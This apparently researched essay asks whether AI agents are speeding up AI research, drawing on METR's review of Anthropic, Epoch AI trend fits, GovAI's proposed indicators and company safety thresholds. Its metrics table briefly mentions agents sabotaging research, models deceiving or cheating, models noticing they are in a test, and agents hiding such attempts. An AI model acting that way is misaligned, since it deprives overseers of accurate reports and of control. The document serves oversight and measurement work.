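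A slow baseline is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the acceleration. When Mythos first lifted Anthropic above its trend, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company had been lagging on the ECI and might just have caught up. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large training run, which brings forward progress that would have come later anyway. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. The later internal models weaken the training-run explanation more than the catch-up explanation. METR accepts that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the acceleration, and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

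Some acceleration is therefore likely, but the public evidence fits a factor of 1.4 about as well as a factor of 2. Anyone who prefers the higher figure is partly trusting METR's reading of documents that nobody else outside the company has seen. There is some reason to trust that reading, since, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

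### What public data show

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated across the field. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can match past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later scores. It fitted the curve to the models released up to a certain date, compared its predictions with the scores of the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It also chose the models in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster even when it isn't.

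Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

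WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have accelerated much less on work that is hard to check. METR's result has the same limitation.

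Epoch AI and METR measured different accelerations. Epoch's began with the first reasoning models in 2024, before Claude Code existed and before agents did much of any company's research. An acceleration of this size can therefore come from a new training method, with little help from AI.

It also complicates METR's baseline, which mixes months from before and after reasoning models arrived. If Anthropic's pace had doubled halfway through the baseline, from one unit a year to two, the average would be 1.5. A pace 1.9 times that average would be 2.85 units a year, which is about 1.4 times the pace at the end of the baseline. The jump in scores when reasoning models appeared would have the opposite effect, because it makes the baseline steeper and so lowers the ratio. Neither effect means that METR's choice of dates was a mistake.

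Public scores have kept rising quickly since then. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. This is mild evidence against the explanation that Anthropic had only been catching up, because catching up would not have required the field's highest score to rise above its trend. However, two models are too few to tell whether the slope has steepened or the score jumped once.

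### The case for crediting AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Capabilities grow through more training compute or better methods, so if Anthropic's compute kept growing at its old pace, its methods must have improved faster.

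Ruling out training compute still leaves several possible reasons for better methods. Anthropic might have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or found an approach that happened to offer many easy gains. AI might also have made its researchers more productive.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Both can be true even if the pace hardly changed between those dates. A new training method usually gives large gains at first and smaller ones later. If progress stayed fast as those gains shrank, something else must have replaced them, and the growing use of agents is an obvious candidate. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons are redacted, so readers can't tell how much it relied on an argument like this.

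The interviews give some support to the view that AI is contributing to the speed-up. Brinsa reports that, according to one researcher, people used to skip some experiments because the coding took a day or two, but now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the largest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The twelvefold gain they report informally comes from emoji votes in Slack polls in October, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

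AI seems to contribute mainly by helping people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits the other evidence that agents are much better at carrying out well-defined work than at choosing what to work on. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that research is close to being automated.

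If speed-ups multiply, AI's percentage share of an acceleration works as an exponent. When AI causes 80 per cent of a twofold acceleration, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else contributes about 1.15. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7 for AI's part. At the same 80 per cent share, AI's part would be about 1.2 if the total acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.4 if it were 3. The uncertainty about the total therefore matters at least as much as the uncertainty about AI's share.

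### Other explanations for the speed-up

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious alternative explanation for the recent speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the speed-up came from progress being easier than before, and gives the gains from reinforcement learning as an example. AI companies had spent years improving pretraining, but large-scale reinforcement learning for language models was new and had more room for improvement.

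This explanation is only partly reassuring, because if AI didn't cause the acceleration, the same effort must have produced more progress than people expected, which would make a future feedback loop stronger. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to revise some part of their view of the loop. His argument holds only if the easy gains last. If reinforcement learning offered a short burst of them, recent progress is weak evidence of what research effort will yield in a few years.

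Growth in experiment compute is a less obvious alternative explanation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can test many more ideas without enlarging its final training runs. Tadepalli applies Greenblatt's formula to software progress, with the same exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute.

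If AI makes researchers four times as productive and research compute grows as before, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If research compute is also four times what it would have been, progress becomes four times as fast. The productivity gain accounts for 55 per cent of that acceleration, measured in doublings, and the extra compute for 45 per cent. Multiplying the share METR attributes to AI by 55 per cent reduces it to 44 per cent. Tadepalli also concludes that the share directly due to AI is below half.

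The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rests on Anthropic's incentives. Only the company's own figures can show whether its research compute grew faster than before. If it did, people could still disagree about what caused the acceleration. If a company buys chips only because it has agents to use them, then in that sense AI caused both parts of the acceleration. The distinction matters more for policy, because if the extra chips were necessary, a limit on research compute would slow progress even though agents kept improving. Tadepalli favours rules of that kind.

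METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities research and safety research. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Moving chips from safety research to capabilities research would speed up progress without changing the company's total compute. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the check would have helped rule it out.

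Tuning to benchmarks could explain part of the rise, even if ability is not improving faster. A company can train on tasks that resemble popular tests, and agents make such tasks easy to produce. AI would then be raising scores, but the models would be improving less than the AECI suggests. METR partly answers this by relying on evidence beyond the AECI and by suggesting that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It also says that the link between its result and broader real-world ability is uncertain. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay, appeared before METR's assessment. Naam has since argued that agents' success on real tasks at OpenAI lags far behind their benchmark results.

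Many outside commentators found METR's result persuasive. Every forecaster on Lifland's team now expects that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI systems that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff will arrive in 2027. The forecaster most optimistic about AI progress had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, lists METR's result among the reasons for expecting superintelligence by 2030. Todd had doubted in the earlier essay that AI was behind Anthropic's jump, but by November, according to Mowshowitz, was extrapolating the company's automation figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

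Most of these reactions take METR's estimate as a starting point, so they are not additional evidence of acceleration. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes half of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2. That would be close to what Greenblatt had expected before the assessment, and the new forecasts would need another justification. Davidson concludes more narrowly that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that compute must limit progress, but that compute could still become the main constraint later.

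### Compute efficiency as a second measure

Researchers can also measure progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a company needed 900 units of compute to reach a certain score last year and needs 300 for the same score now, its methods have become three times as efficient. An index of capabilities combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs. This measure separates them, so it comes closer to measuring what researchers and their agents produce.

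An analyst can estimate yearly gains in training efficiency by finding, for each year, the model that reached a given score with the least compute. A company can get a better estimate by training one small model with last year's recipe and another with this year's, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Running the comparison at several sizes would show whether the gain persists as models grow.

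The two measures have to agree. If training compute and efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold. With index points proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute still tripling, a progress speed-up of *s* implies

yearly gain in efficiency = 9^*s* ÷ 3

| Progress speed-up | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times |
| 1.4 | 7 times |
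| 2 | 27 times |
| 3 | 243 times |

The differences are far larger in compute than on the index. If better methods alone have doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it should be able to match a model from October 2025 with about a twenty-seventh of the compute. Matching a model that used $100 million of compute would then cost less than $4 million, compared with about $14 million at a speed-up of 1.4. Measurements that can't reliably distinguish speed-ups of 1.4 and 2 on an index might therefore distinguish the corresponding sevenfold and 27-fold gains in compute efficiency. The top of METR's range would imply a 243-fold gain in a single year, which is hard to believe, so there is reason to doubt it.

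Outsiders can rarely make the comparison well. Companies seldom publish their training compute, and a small model may have learned from the outputs of a much larger one, whose compute the estimate leaves out. A reasoning model can also reach the same score with less training by using more compute per answer. Some improvements work only at large scale, so the saving measured on a small model may be too low. A new model may also have seen an old benchmark's questions, or many similar ones, during training.

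Anthropic doesn't face most of these problems, because it has its own training records and can rerun its old recipes. METR saw estimates of the company's algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them. Those estimates would probably have given readers a better check on the twofold figure than anything in the published benchmark analysis.

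## Which indicators to track and how to read them together

A record of compute efficiency, like the one Anthropic redacted, could show that a company's methods are improving faster, but it wouldn't show why, and it would be available only after the improvement. Companies therefore need other measurements too, and they already have some. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report drew on private test suites, a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

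### Fourteen metrics

The fullest published list comes from Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They propose fourteen metrics in four groups and rate the feasibility of each. The table lists the metrics they rate highly feasible as low cost.

| Group | What it measures | Cost | Who could collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Agents' scores on research tasks | Low | Companies, outside evaluators | Tests are cleaner than real research |
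| | Agents, people, and both together on the same tasks | Medium | Companies, outside researchers | Results depend on the people's skill |
| | How often safeguards catch an agent told to sabotage research | Medium to high | Companies | Staged attempts may differ from real ones |
| | Models' tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Low | Companies, outside evaluators | Models may notice that they are in a test |
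| | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Low to medium | Companies; outsiders roughly | Doesn't show the cause of a gain |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low | Companies, outside survey teams | People misjudge their own speed |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Medium to high | Companies | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Medium | Companies, with outside software | Misses thought away from the screen |
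| | Defects in agents' work, by level of human review | Medium to high | Companies | Checks may miss the errors agents make |
| | Real attempts by agents to undermine research | Medium to high | Companies | Agents may hide some attempts |
| Organisational | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Low to medium | Companies; outsiders partly | Funding and strategy also change hiring |
| | How compute divides among its uses | Low to medium | Companies; outsiders roughly | Customer demand also changes the split |
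| | Compute's share of research spending | Low | Companies; outsiders from accounts | Rises when chips get dearer |
| | What agents may do without approval | Low to medium | Companies | Written rules may differ from practice |

Several of these metrics concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control what agents do. Agents can produce more work than people have time to read, but they also leave detailed logs, and other AI systems can help check their work. Chan and colleagues would read the oversight measures together. A company has more reason to worry if AI plays a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common than if only one of these changes occurs.

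### Researchers' time

Software on researchers' computers would sort their work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and reviewing agents' output. The company would report the median and mean share of time researchers spend on each.

These shares can give an estimate of labour uplift without anyone timing a task. If agents speed up coding and nothing else, the formula that Kwa uses for labour uplift can be rearranged. With *c*₀ as coding's share of researchers' time before agents and *c*₁ as its share now,

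labour uplift = [(1 − *c*₁) ÷ (1 − *c*₀)]^(1/(1−σ))

where σ again measures how easily extra code makes up for less of other work. If coding falls from 40 to 10 per cent of the day, the uplift is 1.5 at σ = 0 and 2.25 at σ = 0.5. The categories have to be right, however. If researchers spend another 15 per cent of the day reviewing agents' code, that time belongs with coding, and the uplift at σ = 0 is only 1.25.

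The formula fails as σ approaches 1, because researchers then divide their time the same way no matter how fast coding becomes. Unchanged time shares are therefore compatible with either a large uplift or none. The shares can also change because a company has changed its priorities. Staff may dislike having software monitor their screens, so a company might do better to sample a few weeks each quarter than to record everything.

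### Compute and its share of spending

As agents take over research, a company will probably use a larger share of its compute to run them. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing that compute with the amount used to serve customers, since both grow as the company grows. This ratio can give a false alarm when customer demand falls. If agents use 10 per cent of compute and customers use 50, the ratio is 0.2. If customers then use only 40, the ratio rises to 0.25 even though the agents do no more work.

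The share of a company's compute that its agents use can also stay flat while they do far more research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could then support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

The breakdown has to cover all research, because chips move quickly between projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59.2 per cent over the next week. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent, so tracking only the newest model would have greatly overstated the decline.

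Estimates of the compute in a finished model miss most research too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, their figures are 12 and 23 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. For every dollar spent on final runs, these companies spent between three and nine dollars on other research compute. Such a wide range makes the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed for every company and year look doubtful.

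The capital share of research spending is simpler to calculate:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ all research costs

The capital share of research spending, meaning the share that goes to compute, should rise as agents do work that people used to do. Epoch AI has collected 2025 spending figures for Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax, which give a rough idea of its level. Research compute made up 59 per cent of Anthropic's spending, 60 per cent of Z.ai's and 51 per cent of MiniMax's, excluding the compute that served customers. The true capital shares are probably higher, because the remaining money also paid for things like marketing. If half of Anthropic's remaining spending was on research, its capital share was 74 per cent.

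A company's capital share of research spending can rise for reasons other than its use of agents. Suppose a company spends $75 million on research compute and $25 million on researchers. If it doubles its chips to run agents, its capital share rises from 75 to 86 per cent. The share would rise by the same amount if the price of chips doubled, or if the company used the new chips for one large training run.

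Compute prices can change enough to affect the capital share. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's investor research page *Anthropic*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The $5 billion of short-term compute cost more than Anthropic's usual supply, so part of the rise in costs reflects higher prices and isn't evidence of automation. Reporting chip-hours per researcher alongside the capital share would remove the effect of prices.

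### Headcount and permissions

Falling headcount may be a very late sign of automation. Chan and colleagues expect people's work to become more valuable before full automation, because agents make each researcher more productive, so companies may keep hiring. If agents improve quickly, a company may also sideline employees before it changes whom it hires or dismisses, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

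The mix of jobs could change before the total number does. A company that stops hiring junior research engineers but keeps hiring research scientists probably expects agents to do the engineers' work. A growing gap between the most and least productive researchers could also mean that some use agents much better than others. This gap is hard to measure, though, because researchers' contributions are difficult to separate and an agent can inflate anyone's count of code changes.

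Permission lists take fairly little extra work to produce because companies already have to decide what their agents may do. A list might state whether an agent can change production code, start a training run, deploy a model or open sensitive data, and who has to approve it. Approval can become a formality, so a company could also report how many requests people refuse and how long they spend on each one. It would also be useful to report the largest experiment an agent may start by itself. If that limit rose from ten chip-hours to 10,000 within a year, agents would have gained real control over research compute, even if the rest of the list stayed the same.

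### How much warning each indicator gives

Tests are leading indicators because a model has to be able to do a job before a company can give it that job. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy. The time agents take to master the lower skills gives a hint about when they will master the highest. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two skills. METR's evaluation-design task now tests a small part of them.

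METR's time horizons show how much warning a test could provide. A company might expect agents to transform its research once their time horizon reached 160 hours, or about a working month. The current horizon is 27 hours, so if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in about nine months. But the 27-hour estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by more than four months either way, and the 160-hour threshold would also be a guess.

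Delegation, time shares, permissions and the compute used by agents are concurrent indicators, and a company can see them change within weeks. They can still give outsiders some warning because the resulting models come out later. Denain and Wu matched each period's research spending to models released one quarter later. If that lag is right, a company that published these figures promptly would give the public roughly three months' notice.

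Compute-efficiency gains and capability trends are lagging indicators. They come closest to measuring the pace of AI progress itself, but it takes several models to tell a lasting change from a single jump. If the pace has doubled and confirming it takes six months, models will have improved in that time as much as they would have in a year at the old pace.

Small changes in the share of work automated also matter more as that share nears 100 per cent. By Amdahl's law, if agents do half of the work instantly, labour uplift is 2, and raising their share to 54 per cent increases uplift to only 2.2. Raising their share from 95 to 99 per cent, also four percentage points, would increase uplift from 20 to 100. Chan and colleagues warn that removing the last bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

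### Seven quarters at an invented company

More data may not settle the argument about acceleration. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain away contrary evidence. One side saw lasting bottlenecks where the other saw skills that agents would learn next. It therefore helps to decide in advance what each pattern in the indicators would mean.

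The company in this table is invented. Its research staff and research compute grow at their usual rates throughout.

| Indicator | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' success on a fixed test of planning experiments | 5% | 6% | 8% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Research compute spent on running agents | 2% | 6% | 12% | 14% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Experiments per researcher | 10 | 20 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 34 | 36 |
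| Researchers' time spent choosing ideas and interpreting results | 40% | 39% | 40% | 52% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Changes adopted in the main training recipe | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Compute needed to match a fixed older model | 100 | 76 | 58 | 42 | 30 | 17 | 10 |

By the third quarter, researchers run three times as many experiments and agents use six times the share of compute, but research is no faster. The company adopts no more changes than before, and the compute needed to match the older model falls by about 24 per cent a quarter, which is the usual pace if methods triple in efficiency each year. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a similar pattern in product development, where a team can now test ideas faster and more cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before.

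In the fourth and fifth quarters, the number of experiments levels off, and better coding agents would add little. Researchers shift their effort to the remaining bottleneck, spending 60 per cent of their time choosing ideas and interpreting results, up from 40. At σ = 0, that implies a labour uplift of 1.5. With equal weights on labour and compute, research output should rise by a factor of about 1.2, the square root of 1.5. The last two rows are consistent with this, since the company adopts ten changes a quarter instead of eight and its methods improve about 1.2 times as fast.

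Research actually accelerates in the sixth quarter. Researchers spend less time on ideas and interpretation, yet the company adopts 16 changes a quarter, and its methods improve about twice as fast as at the start. If methods used to supply half of all progress and training compute still grows at its old rate, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast as at the start. An early warning came one quarter before, when agents' success on the planning test rose from 15 to 35 per cent.

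The activity measures would have signaled an acceleration too early. The number of experiments and the amount of agent compute grew fastest in the first three quarters, before progress sped up, and rose only slightly once it did.

Even the last two quarters have other possible explanations. If one of the 16 changes accounted for most of the gain, the company probably made a single discovery and may soon return to its old pace. Gains spread evenly over all 16 would suggest a faster search. More research compute could also be responsible. With equal weights, an unexpected doubling of compute would by itself have made methods improve 1.4 times as fast, leaving another factor of 1.4 to attribute to agents.

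A different pattern would fit what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie". As agents took over planning, researchers would keep finding new kinds of work that only people could do. The company might speed up a great deal and still need its staff. A fixed list of time categories would hide this, so the company would have to record new tasks as they appeared.

### What outsiders can follow

The interval between model releases is public, but it is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. A company that released one model a year, each gaining 12 points on a capabilities index, could switch to releasing four a year, each gaining 3 points. The interval would shrink by three quarters while the rate of progress stayed the same. Index gains per year avoid this problem, though they reflect only the models a company has chosen to release.

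Job advertisements show which roles a company still wants to fill, and sites such as LinkedIn give a rough count of its research staff. Neither can show whether a team has stopped growing because of agents or because of a tight budget.

Estimates of total compute have become fairly good. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports, based on OpenAI's disclosures, that the company used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the leading companies are taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI expects that they could keep growing faster than the world's supply for only a few more years. After that, slower compute growth could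 hold back their research even if agents kept getting better.

How companies divide that compute is much harder to see. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays figures from the Financial Times. Epoch AI says OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget near $17 billion. OpenAI's capital share was about 45 per cent if half of that went to research and 67 per cent if three quarters did, a difference large enough that it could hide several years of change.

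Company filings for investors should help, and Denain and Wu call them their best source so far. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, made the company's finances public before a planned share sale. But Sacra's figures from the amended filing give a single line for compute and infrastructure, without separating research from serving customers. Revenue is easier to track but less directly related to research. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that growth came from customers adopting coding agents, and adoption could continue even if the next model took as long to build as the last one.

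A company's best model is the hardest thing to see from outside. OpenAI's staff were running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026. Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents climbed steeply in late July, from about $150 a day to roughly $600 by late August, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The guess is plausible, though a higher price per token could also explain part of the rise.

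Even a short delay before release can hide a large gain. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that a company keeps to itself for three months could have a horizon 1.8 times as long as the best public model's, or 3.2 times as long after six months. The gap also grows when progress speeds up. If a company's pace doubles and it still waits three months, outsiders miss six months of progress at the old rate. Toner and colleagues think companies may also wait longer as their best models become more useful for research. They list the gap between internal and public models among the indicators that would be especially feasible to collect. A company could report it by publishing the date when most of its staff got access to each model.

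### When an indicator becomes a target

People tend to change their behavior when they are judged by a number, and several of these indicators are vulnerable to this effect, known as Goodhart's law. If managers reward staff for using agents, staff can start agents that do nothing useful. A company that wants to look as if people are in charge can require a click of approval for every action. Companies can also move researchers into product teams to change their research headcount, or count compute for internal agents as testing.

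The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, while Toner and colleagues note that companies may select information that attracts investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as putting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. If so, Anthropic could feel pressure both to show investors that agents do much of its research and to tell regulators that people still control it.

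Using several indicators makes deception harder because the figures have to be consistent with each other. A company that claimed its agents did little research would have trouble explaining why they used a fifth of its research compute. Outside evaluators can also keep some test tasks secret, interview a random sample of staff and check reported compute against the computing cluster's records. Changing the indicators every few months would make them harder to game but would also make trends harder to follow. It is better to keep a small core fixed for years and replace the rest as agents and research methods change.

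Honest reporting can also mislead. Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. Code, tokens and test scores are easy to collect, so people will probably quote them most often. A list of changes made by agents that reached a main training run would take more work to compile but would be much better evidence of faster research.

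## The thresholds companies have set for AI-driven acceleration

An indicator changes what a company does only if someone has decided in advance what level calls for action. People who work on AI safety call that level a tripwire. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all included tripwires for AI-driven acceleration of AI research in their safety policies. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had crossed its own. It based that finding on a forecast, and its policy now requires it to do less after crossing the tripwire than earlier versions did.

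### What counts as crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. Debate since the summer has focused on the second, "dramatic acceleration".

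To meet Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, capabilities must be observed or expected to improve at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest pace the company sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than hiring or extra compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and still greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that used to grow ninefold a year would have to grow about 81-fold a year.

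The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. It meets that test if it is an agent better than human research scientists, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

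A fivefold speed-up is much further away than a twofold one. Under the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, if better methods used to supply half of all progress, doubling the pace takes a labour uplift of 9 and quintupling it takes 81. OpenAI's High level is much closer. The company's median respondent would give up 40 per cent of headcount for frontier agents, which amounts to two thirds of an extra colleague for each person who remains. This crude evidence suggests that OpenAI's agents were a little short of High.

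OpenAI's recent ratings in cybersecurity, another category in the framework, show how it applies the levels. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity, and that it could no longer rule out Critical. It then released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates self-improvement separately, and a model that excels at finding security flaws may still be a poor judge of research ideas.

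Google DeepMind set its first levels for machine-learning research in May 2024. Its example for the lower level was a model that could make algorithmic progress three times as fast. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework gives no such figure. One level now applies if AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, and a separate level applies to a model that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

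Some developers, including Meta and xAI, have published frameworks with no threshold for AI research. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control.

| Threshold | What it measures | Level | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of capability gains | 2 times | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help |
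| Anthropic, substitution | Ability to replace staff | All research scientists and engineers | Their cost, within a factor of 5 |
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | One strong mid-career engineer | Researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time per model generation, or research ability | One fifth of the time, or superhuman research | Pace in 2024, or human scientists |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |
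| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to replace staff | Any AI research team at Google | Their cost, roughly equal |

OpenAI at least names a year for its baseline. Anthropic's baseline depends on when AI's contribution became significant, and people can disagree about that date by a year or more. By August 2025, for example, Anthropic's staff already used Claude in 60 per cent of their work.

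### How Anthropic's test changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research. The March 2025 policy still required Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a threshold.

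The entry-level test became hard to apply as models approached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. A model can be far better than an entry-level researcher at writing code and far worse at noticing that an experiment makes no sense. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level test. It still addresses part of the old concern through a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work.

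Anthropic's February rewrite defined acceleration as making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. Doubling the pace of capabilities progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

The period used as a baseline matters even more. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress meant a rise of about 1,200-fold, which it rounded to 1,000. Version 3.4 uses an illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, so doubling the rate of progress means growing 81-fold in a year. At the earlier rate, 81-fold growth would equal only about 1.2 years of progress. If the ninefold figure is close to Anthropic's real baseline, the company has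 made this part of the test far easier to meet.

Under Anthropic's July revision, by contrast, AI that only offsets a slowdown in research progress does not meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. For example, if ideas became harder to find, progress might fall to half its old rate without AI but stay level with the help of agents. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but there would be no visible acceleration. Anthropic wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

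That choice is reasonable if the main concern is how much time society has to prepare, which depends on the overall pace, but it is less suited to concerns about control. In the example, agents would be doing much of the research, and people could lose their understanding of it even if the threshold were never crossed.

### Anthropic's verdicts from February to November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February with the new policy, rated the risk from automated research "very low". It acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could do long software engineering tasks to a high standard, but judged that the model was far from being able to fully automate research in any key field.

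METR agreed about the risk but found the argument inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the argument alone. This was partly because the 16-person staff survey was weak. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. It recommended reporting evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic planned to amend the public report, so METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the expected changes.

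Partial acceleration was the main issue by the August report, which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the latest rewording of the threshold. Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

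Anthropic thought factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but that its models had been a key reason the faster pace continued.

In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. The two organisations disagreed less than the word "plausible" might suggest, since Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both still leaned towards "not crossed" for that date.

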